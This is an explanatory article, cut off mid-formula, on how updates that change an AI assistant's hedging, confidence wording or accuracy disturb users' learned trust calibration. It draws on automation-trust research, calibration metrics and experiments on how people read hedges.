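# How Changes in an AI Model's Hedging Affect Users' Trust Calibration

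## Trust calibration, hedging and model updates

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's reliability. Researchers first studied it in people who work with automation, such as pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, and later in people who use AI assistants. Someone who uses an assistant every day learns how much to rely on it partly from how confident its answers sound. What they learn stays useful only while the assistant expresses confidence in the same way, and companies change their assistants often.

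Suppose a user notices that her assistant's mistakes cluster in answers that begin with "I think", so she checks those and accepts the rest. In a typical hundred answers, twenty begin with "I think", and eight of those are wrong. Four of the other eighty are also wrong, so her checks catch eight of the twelve errors. After an update, the assistant stops writing "I think", but its answers are otherwise unchanged. Under her rule she now has nothing to check, so she accepts all twelve errors, even though the assistant is still 88% accurate and she applies the rule as carefully as before.

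### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which with an assistant means acting on an answer without checking it. Lee and See took this distinction from a social psychology framework in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and an office worker may distrust an answer but paste it in because the report is due in ten minutes. An experiment that counts accepted answers therefore measures reliance, and any conclusion about trust requires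 a further inference.

Overreliance is reliance beyond what the assistant's accuracy justifies. Underreliance is checking or ignoring answers that were good enough to use. Both terms describe habits better than single decisions. The user above let four errors through even before the update, but she was accepting answers from a group that was right 95% of the time. That may be sensible if checking is more trouble than the occasional mistake. It depends on the stakes, since a 95% chance of being right is enough for a pub quiz but too low for a drug dose.

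In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley had called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse", terms that are still common in automation research. They used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who must work with the result. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

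Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse most often to false alarms, which become more common when designers overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault occurs once in a thousand checks, an alarm that catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of fault-free checks will produce about ten false alarms for every true one. A hedge on a correct answer resembles a false alarm. In the opening case, twelve of the twenty hedges were on correct answers, but the hedge was still worth heeding because the hedged answers contained two thirds of all the errors. If the assistant had hedged on all hundred answers, only twelve of the hundred hedges would have been on wrong answers, and a reasonable user might have stopped paying attention to them.

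Overreliance and underreliance depend partly on how well users' trust fits what the system can do. Lee and See use the terms calibration, resolution and specificity to describe that fit. Calibration is how closely trust matches the system's ability. If a satnav predicts a driver's arrival to within five minutes on nine trips out of ten, and she expects about that accuracy, her trust is well calibrated. She overtrusts the satnav if she treats the predicted time as certain, and distrusts it if she ignores the prediction and leaves an hour early for everything.

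Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates better performance from worse. A weather forecast for tomorrow is much more reliable than one for a day next week, so someone who trusts both equally has poor resolution, even if their trust is about right on average.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of a system or particular moments. A driver with high functional specificity trusts her car's cruise control but doubts its parking aid, while a driver with low functional specificity has a single opinion of the whole car. A driver with high temporal specificity stops trusting the satnav when it loses its signal in a tunnel and trusts it again on the far side. With low temporal specificity, trust follows only the long-run record.

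Effective hedging gives a user's trust resolution, meaning that her trust varies with how reliable each answer is. Before the update, the user in the opening case could tell the assistant's strong answers from its weak ones. After it, her average level of trust is only somewhat off (she expects 95% of unhedged answers to be right, and 88% are), but she can no longer tell the strong answers from the weak ones. Her trust also has low temporal specificity, because it still reflects the months before the update.

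### Hedges, strengtheners and plain statements

A hedge is wording that signals doubt, such as "I think", "perhaps" or "I'm not sure, but". A strengthener is wording that signals certainty, such as "I'm certain" or "undoubtedly". A plain statement, such as "The capital is Nouakchott", has neither.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) explain in *Navigating the Grey Area* that the central kind of hedge in linguistics is a word like "somewhat" or "about", which makes a claim less precise. Phrases like "I think" lower the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing its content. Linguists call these phrases plausibility shields, and some do not count them as hedges. Research on language models usually groups both kinds as "weakeners". Phrases that name a source, such as "according to Wikipedia", can signal either doubt or certainty.

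Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, collected 105 different weakeners and 76 strengtheners from nine language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They also found phrases in between, which readers interpreted in very different ways. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a weakener 32%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. So the wording carried some information, but far less than a phrase like "I'm certain" implies. The models were from 2023, and the figures for a current assistant would differ.

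In their experiment, human readers relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with a strengthener. These readers treated an unhedged answer as a confident one, so an update that deletes "I think", as in the opening case, raises the assistant's expressed confidence (how sure it says or implies it is, in words or numbers). The update also changes the assistant's hedging style, which covers how often it hedges, which words it uses, and how likely it is to be right when it hedges.

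### Model calibration

Model calibration is the match between a model's expressed confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and states 70% confidence in each. If 70 are right, the model is well calibrated at that level. If 50 are right, it is overconfident, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident.

The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

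$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the model's average stated confidence in the bin. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. If the model gives another 100 answers at 90% confidence, in addition to the 100 at 70%, and 75 of the new answers are right, the gap is 0 in the 70% bin and 0.15 in the 90% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.075.

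ECE can only be calculated if every answer has a numerical confidence. When an assistant writes "I think" or "I'm certain" instead, someone must first assign each phrase a probability, and the result depends on that choice. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also notes that the score changes with the number of bins, and that a model that is usually right can earn a deceptively good score by sounding equally confident about everything. The assistant in the opening case is right 88% of the time and attaches "88% sure" to every answer, so its ECE is exactly 0, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

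### Model to facts, user to model

Model calibration concerns how well the assistant's confidence matches the facts, while trust calibration concerns how well the user's trust matches the assistant's abilities. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction, calling the first "confidence calibration" and treating it as a property of the system alone.

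Researchers can measure the user's side with nearly the same formula. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, replace the model's stated confidence with the accuracy that people perceive:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{AI}}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{human}}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The bins still group answers by the AI's stated confidence, but $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{human}}(B_m)$ is now the share of answers in the bin that participants judged to be correct. The model's own calibration no longer enters the formula, so a badly overconfident assistant can score well if its users have learned to discount what it says. Because participants give yes-or-no judgements, the measure can also show a gap for someone who understands the AI perfectly. A participant who knows that a group of answers is right 70% of the time does best by judging every one of them correct,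 and the formula then gives a gap of 0.3.

Such users have learned a confidence mapping, a link between how sure the assistant sounds and how likely it is to be right. Li and Steyvers describe this mapping with two quantities. Baseline trust is how likely the user thinks the assistant is to be right, apart from how sure it sounds. Confidence sensitivity is how strongly the assistant's expressed confidence affects the user's judgement.

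Because the two matches are separate, an update can improve one and damage the other. For example, an assistant might state 90% confidence on half its answers and 60% on the rest, and be overconfident by twenty points throughout. A long-standing user has learned to subtract twenty points. The developers then fix the overconfidence by correcting the stated confidence without changing any answers.

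| Version | Answers | Stated confidence | Actually right | User expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Stronger half | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Old | Weaker half | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| New | Stronger half | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| New | Weaker half | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The model's ECE falls from 0.20 to 0, but the gap between the accuracy the user expects and the actual accuracy rises from 0 to 0.20. If she accepts only answers she expects to be right at least 60% of the time, she accepted the stronger half before the update and now checks every answer. The model's better calibration has led her to underrely on it. If the old version had been underconfident by 20 points, she would have learned to add 20 to its stated confidence. After the update, she would then take a calibrated 50% for 70% and accept the answer, which is a more dangerous mistake than checking too much.

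Updates that raise accuracy can do similar damage. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a discharged patient will be readmitted. After a year she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she has no way of knowing. Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with paid online workers who sorted objects with help from an AI adviser. Halfway through 150 rounds, the adviser's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the better adviser made new kinds of errors, the workers scored lower than those whose adviser had never improved. Researchers who study language models call such cases negative flips, a term *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses for newer versions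 that do worse on particular tasks while improving overall.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it stays right on the cases where users had learned to trust the old version. They score compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. This definition is too narrow for hedging because it covers only whether answers are right or wrong. In the opening case, the update changed no answers, so it scores a perfect 1, but it tripled the errors that reached the user. Answers and hedging style therefore need separate compatibility checks.

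### What counts as an update

An update is any change by the provider that alters how the assistant answers the same question. The most visible kind is a new default model, released with a new name and an announcement. A provider can also revise the model without announcing it or changing its name, or change only the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

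Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a change silent when it materially affects what users see and the provider does not publicly disclose it. They sort changes by whether they alter the model itself, alter the system around it (including the system prompt and the routing that decides which model handles a question), or appear only on particular surfaces. In the third case, the chatbot and the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model) behave differently under one name. A model can also change over time while its name stays the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek changed the model behind its API name "deepseek-chat" across ten documented releases in nineteen months.

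*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes an apparent unannounced change to Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In October 2025, the researchers used a test prompt to score how far Grok validated ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the web version, scores ranged from 10 to 92 at first and from 70 to 75 two weeks later. The API average was 24.8 both times, which suggests that only the web version changed. Musk shared a post that cited people inside xAI and described new system prompts. These prompts probably caused the change, but xAI did not document it.

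Anthropic is more open about its Claude apps. Its *System prompts* page has dated versions of the instructions, but not the ones used in chats with web search turned on. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) tracks the revisions in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. Anthropic changed the prompt for its Haiku 4.5 model in January 2026, three months after the original, and the prompt for Opus 4 twice, without a new version number in either case. Such instructions can directly affect hedging. For example, the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 includes an instruction to keep "disclaimers and caveats" brief.

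Chatbot users usually know less about which model version they are using than developers, who can often request a dated version by name. Of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, seven run both an API and a chatbot, and none of these disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using at a given time.

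## How people read hedges before they have experience with an assistant

A new user hasn't yet seen how often an assistant's answers are right. When the assistant writes "I'm not sure, but", she has to interpret the phrase much as she would if a person had written it, along with whatever she already believes about AI. She will probably assume an unhedged answer is confident, as readers did in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

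A new user's baseline trust in an assistant starts as a guess, and these guesses vary widely. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment that let participants fact-check a chatbot, some checked every answer because they assumed the questions were too hard for it, while others never felt any need to check. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot's tone was warm than when it was neutral.

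### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied how people react to hedges from an unfamiliar system. They gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen because most lay people could not answer them and a quick web search would not settle them. Participants could use any source they liked.

Three groups also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine. The text came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges. In the second, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group worked without AI.

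The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. If participants were more careful with hedged answers, it was because of what they already took hedges to mean.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Own answers correct | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% | 3.25 |
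| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% | – |

For the group without AI, "agreed" means they reached the same answer as the AI on their own. This group was also the most accurate, which is unsurprising since the AI was wrong half the time.

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in it, were less keen to use it and got more answers right than people who saw no hedges. All four differences were significant. Impersonal hedges changed agreement, confidence and accuracy in the same directions, but by less, and none of those differences was significant.

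The same data suggest that the two kinds of hedge work differently. Reading "I'm not sure" on some answers seems to have made people warier of the others as well. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, participants in the first-person group still found the right answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges seem to have mainly lowered trust in the hedged answers. Agreement in the impersonal group fell from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones, while the drop in the first-person group, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant. This comparison is tentative because Kim and colleagues did not test it directly.

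Participants' explanations fit it, though. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, against 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Unlike "I'm not sure", which describes the speaker, "it's not clear" describes the evidence. A few participants thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability or to make the system seem more human, and someone who believes that has little reason to check a hedged answer.

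Suppose an update replaces "I'm not sure" with "it's not clear" and changes nothing else. The experiment provides good evidence that users would be more willing to use the assistant, since the two hedged groups differed significantly on that measure. It also provides some evidence that they would rely on it more, because only the first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement compared with no hedges. But the two hedged groups' agreement rates, 74.8% and 77.6%, did not differ significantly from each other. The phrases also differed in more than grammatical person, since some of the first-person hedges included "I would guess", which sounds weaker than "it seems like".

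Hedges make participants less accurate when the AI's answer is right. In the impersonal group, participants answered correctly 94.8% of the time when the AI was right and did not hedge, and 83.1% when it was right but hedged. With first-person hedges, accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 89.2%.

Showing doubt in ways other than worded hedges can even increase reliance. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They showed uncertainty as one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of. People who saw the shading agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided. Perhaps the detailed warnings made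 people think the answer had already been checked. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The effect of hedges is harder to see in everyday use. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to label users' replies to 368,644 checkable answers in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Hedged answers tended to draw more requests for support and more objections than other answers, with a slight tilt towards requests. Designers would hope for roughly this pattern, but the difficulty of a question may cause both the hedge and the user's doubt. Many of these users had presumably used chatbots before, so their replies reflect learned habits as well as first impressions. The logs also don't show whether users checked answers outside the chat.

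### What the model's confidence is and what readers take it to be

The hedges in Kim and colleagues' study were random, but an assistant's hedges could reflect its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence readers pick up from its answers. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word. Researchers can use these probabilities to work out how strongly the model favours its chosen answer, but users normally see only the text.

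The main experiments involved 301 Americans and three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The researchers then compared participants' estimates with the model's confidence in two ways. The calibration gap is the participants' ECE minus the model's ECE, with participants' estimates taking the place of stated confidence. The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which they measured with the area under the curve, or AUC:

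$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}} I(C_i > C_j)$$

Here $N_{+}$ and $N_{-}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ is the confidence in right answer $i$, $C_j$ is the confidence in wrong answer $j$, and $I$ is 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus the participants' AUC.

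With the models' default explanations, participants scored about 0.6 at telling good answers from bad ones for all three models. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so it contained some information about answer quality that the explanations did not convey. On the exam questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic judged the answers no better than others did.

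In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each explanation was long, short, or just the answer with the certainty phrase. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Participants were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty, so they understood the phrases in the intended order. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An update that makes answers longer could therefore raise users' confidence even if the hedges stay the same.

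Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence $p$. Their rule uses two thresholds:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{“not sure”} & p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{“somewhat sure”} & \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{“sure”} & p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5 the best thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a model confidence of 0.70 would begin "I am somewhat sure". The rule narrowed both gaps for every model:

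| Model | Calibration gap, default | Calibration gap, with rule | Discrimination gap, default | Discrimination gap, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.160 | 0.046 | 0.162 | 0.057 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.137 | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.024 | −0.030 | 0.188 | 0.092 |

The negative figure means participants' estimates were better calibrated than the model's own confidence. Participants' ECE for GPT-3.5 fell from 0.264 to 0.150, and their AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694.

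The researchers simulated the rule, so no participant used an assistant that followed it. Participants saw the wordings in a balanced mix, and the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They also tuned the thresholds on the same data, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new data. But the choice of thresholds was not critical. Averaged over all the settings they tried for GPT-3.5, participants' ECE was 0.203 and their AUC 0.649, still better than with default explanations.

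The rule did not make participants' answers to the exam questions more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers, and chose them 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Hedges did help Kim and colleagues' participants find more right answers, possibly because those participants could check doubtful answers on the web.

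The thresholds also affect how reliable the answers given with each phrase are. If a developer lowered GPT-3.5's first threshold from 0.65 to 0.50, every answer with a confidence between those values would change from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure". A new user would trust those answers more, although they would be no more accurate.

### Why readers disagree about the same words

People broadly agreed about which styles sounded more confident, but these averages leave out a good deal of disagreement. When Steyvers and colleagues compared how pairs of participants rated the nine combinations of wording and length, the average correlation was about 0.55 on the exam questions and 0.34 on the trivia.

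Psychologists have studied for decades how differently people interpret hedges, mostly using phrases about events, such as "rain is likely". Readers have taken "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 95%. Each person's usage is fairly stable over time, so most of the variation is between people.

People can misread a hedge even when it has an official definition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested the IPCC's phrases on 25 samples of people in 24 countries. According to the university news site Fordham Now, most participants took "very likely" to mean a probability of around 70%. Printing the numbers next to the words helped, and for the most extreme phrases it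 doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the IPCC's.

More recently, over 5,000 people took an online quiz by Adam Kucharski, who describes the results in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. They gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases and disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British intelligence reports define as a 40–50% chance. Asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, they split almost evenly. Country made little difference. An American's estimate was typically 1.03 times a Briton's, or about 62% where the Briton said 60%. The participants were volunteers, but if that pattern holds more widely, a developer can infer very little from a user's country about how she reads "likely". *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (Willems, Albers and Smeets, 2019) likewise reports large variation among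 881 native speakers of Dutch, some of them statisticians.

How people read a hedge depends on the event it describes as well as on the reader. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express uncertainty in words, cites a 1986 finding by Wallsten and colleagues that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. Later studies found that people also read a phrase as a higher probability when the consequences are more severe, even if the events are equally common. "Possible" may therefore suggest a greater chance for a dangerous side effect than for an equally common mild one. Most of this research concerns the chance of an event, while an assistant's "I think" concerns the chance that its answer is right, so the exact figures may not apply to assistants.

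Some developers' methods rely on how people interpret hedges on average. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to match their hedges to their confidence, using average readings of 35 common phrases from earlier research. These averages are a sensible starting point, but many users will read the same phrase as expressing much more or much less confidence than the average.

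This is why a single rewording can affect some users and leave others alone. Suppose an assistant has been calling certain answers "likely", and an update calls the same answers "very likely". Three users each accept an answer only if they think it has at least a 75% chance of being right:

| User | Reads "likely" as | Reads "very likely" as | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 90% | Accepts | Accepts |
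| Ben | 65% | 80% | Checks | Accepts |
| Carla | 55% | 70% | Checks | Checks |

Only Ben changes what he does after the update. If the answers are right 80% of the time, the update has made his reading accurate. If they are right 65% of the time, he was reading the old phrase correctly and now overrelies on the answers. Neither phrase suits all three people in either case, because Carla underrelies in the first case and Anna overrelies in the second, both before and after the update.

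### Hedges in other languages

Kim and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all tested people in the United States, in English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited bilingual people, 45 each for French, German and Japanese, all with advanced English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, participants saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to use the AI's answer or look it up later. Because the same people took part in both languages, differences between groups of people cannot explain the results.

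Participants relied on answers with strengtheners (phrases that express high certainty) 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied on every kind of certainty phrase, including hedges, more in Japanese than in English. French and German hedges worked about as well as English ones, though people relied slightly less on plain statements in those languages.

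The likely reason is that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so a hedge gives a listener less reason for doubt. Language models also hedge more in Japanese. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to say how certain it was, 59% of its Japanese phrases were weak, compared with about 4% in English. Participants discounted the extra hedges, so those counts alone don't show that Japanese users were safer from overreliance.

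Japanese speakers may face more risk from confident wording than English speakers do. GPT-4o was wrong in 14.9% of its Japanese answers that contained a strengthener, compared with 11.3% in English. Multiplying these error rates by the rates at which users relied on such answers gives an 11.7% chance in Japanese, and a 7.5% chance in English, that such an answer is wrong and the user relies on it anyway. Making an assistant hedge more often in every language might therefore reduce overreliance noticeably among English speakers but much less among Japanese speakers.

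## How users learn what an assistant's confidence is worth

After a few weeks with an assistant, a user has seen some of its answers turn out right and others wrong, and can start to correct her first reading of its hedges. She can learn how often the assistant is right overall, which changes her baseline trust. She can also learn how much its wording reveals about each answer, which changes her confidence sensitivity. Early research on automation dealt mainly with overall trust because most of the machines gave no indication of confidence.

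### How trust follows a machine's recent performance

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an equation for how trust in a machine changes from one trial to the next. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with automatic controllers and rated their trust in it as they went along. On some trials the plant had a fault, so that a controller delivered more or less than the operator had set. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted the equation for fighter pilots. With its coefficients multiplied out, the original is:

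$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1}$$

$T_t$ is trust on trial $t$, on a scale from 1 to 10. $P$ is how well the operator and the plant performed together, as a percentage of the best possible result. $F$ is the size of the fault, from 0 (no fault) through 1 (the controller was off by 15%) to 4 (off by 35%). A little over half of the previous trial's trust carries over. A fault lowers trust at once, and good performance raises it. The terms for the previous trial's fault and performance have the opposite signs from those for the current trial because $T_{t-1}$ already includes their effects and would otherwise carry too much of them forward.

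Suppose a fault of size 4 occurs and performance stays the same. The equation gives these changes in trust, compared with a plant that had no fault:

| Fault | Same trial | One trial later | Two later | Three later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts one trial | −2.96 | −0.50 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Continues | −2.96 | −3.46 | −3.75 | −3.91 |

After a single fault, trust falls by almost three points and recovers most of the loss on the next trial. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling, but by less each time, and settles about 4.1 points below where it started. A real fault would usually hurt performance as well, and every ten-point drop in performance would lower trust by another 0.62 points on the same trial.

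Lee and Moray tried adding terms for older trials, but these did not improve the fit. In the equation, older events affect trust only through their remaining effect on the previous trial's trust. Faults also had effects spread over several trials in Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which reports four experiments with the same kind of plant.

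Experienced users may base their trust on a longer history. Raeth and Reising noted that the original participants were inexperienced, and replaced the previous trial with a weighted average of many trials. They assumed that a seasoned pilot weights older events more evenly than a novice does. In a simulated mission with seven faults, the novice's trust fell to 14% of its maximum and the seasoned pilot's to 19%, but the novice's trust returned to 90% about 17 minutes sooner. No pilots took part, so the figures only illustrate the assumption. If the assumption is right, long-standing users of an assistant would lose less trust after one bad answer, but would also be slower to adjust when the assistant really has changed.

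Lee found that operators' use of the automation depended on both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own ability to run the plant by hand. A model that included both factors and each operator's personal leaning explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. Lee and Moray (1994) likewise found that people were more likely to use automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. A user who speaks French but no German might trust an assistant's translations into both languages equally but rewrite only the French ones.

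Trust changes with recent events, so the timing of a measurement affects the result. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) contrasts trust measured at a single moment with how trust changes over time. Two people can report the same trust in a system on the same day while one's trust is falling and the other's is rising.

Lee and Moray's equation uses a single trust score for the whole system. This makes it a reasonable account of baseline trust, but it cannot represent a user who accepts an assistant's plain statements and checks the answers that begin with "I think". Users can only check selectively in this way if the system indicates which outputs are doubtful.

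### Pilots and shoppers who could see a machine's confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other fifteen saw its continually updated confidence.

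Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, adds that the aid was 70% reliable overall, that the display covered the current trial and the previous four, and that pilots without the display made about twice as many errors on the main task.

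This is good evidence that confidence for each case can be more useful than an overall average, but it is weaker evidence about learning. The pilots may have learned over the 28 approaches how reliable the system was at each level of confidence, or they may have trusted the display from the start and done well because it was accurate. Comparing the two groups can't show which happened.

Price raises a related objection to a 2009 experiment by Spain and Bliss, in which an aid for spotting targets showed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence. People followed the aid more when it showed higher confidence. But the stated confidence always matched how often a target was there, so people who believed the number and people who had learned from the aid's record would have behaved alike. To tell these two groups apart, an experimenter has to make the stated confidence wrong and see whether people correct for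 it.

Confidence displays don't always help, either. Price had people choose prescription drug plans with a computer's advice and compared several displays of its confidence, including numbers, bars, pie charts, colours and faces. None changed people's trust or improved their decisions compared with no display. She doubts that participants used the confidence information, and suggests that its value depends on the task. Comparing many plans already takes a lot of attention, and a confidence score is one more thing to consider. Users could likewise overlook a hedge in the middle of a long answer about insurance.

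### Learning to correct a misleading confidence score

Li and Steyvers deliberately made an AI's stated confidence inaccurate. They recruited 200 people online for a task that took about nine minutes. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and its stated confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct, found out at once whether their judgement was right, and earned a cent if it was.

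The dots gave participants no useful information because there were equal numbers of each colour. The only useful information was the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time in every condition, so a participant who always trusted it, or never did, would score 50%. Participants did not know how accurate the AI was or how its confidence related to its accuracy.

Each participant worked with one of four AIs. The standard AI was usually above 50% confident when it was right and below 50% when it was wrong. The overconfident AI had higher confidence scores throughout, and the underconfident AI had lower ones. The reversed AI was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. The typical scores below come from the midpoints of the distributions that Li and Steyvers used.

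| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Best rule | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

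All four groups improved significantly. By the last ten trials, people with the overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as people with the standard one, so a constant bias in the AI's confidence did no lasting harm to their performance. The overconfident AI misled people most at the start, when they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. People's estimates of the AI's accuracy also moved closer to its actual accuracy in every group.

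The standard group began at 62% accuracy, which is surprisingly low. Taking the AI's confidence at face value, by accepting answers above 50% and rejecting those below, would have given them about 97% from the first trial. Doing the same with the reversed AI would have made almost every decision wrong, yet that group began at 42%. So participants gave the AI's confidence some weight at first, but not much. Perhaps they were still trying to judge the dots for themselves, in which case some of the later improvement came from no longer doing so.

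### How the mapping changes after each answer

To explain the improvement, Li and Steyvers fitted a model of participants' confidence mapping. The model works with log-odds. An 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. A 20% chance has log-odds of −1.39, and a 50% chance has log-odds of 0. The model links the AI's stated confidence $c$ to the accuracy $v$ that the user perceives:

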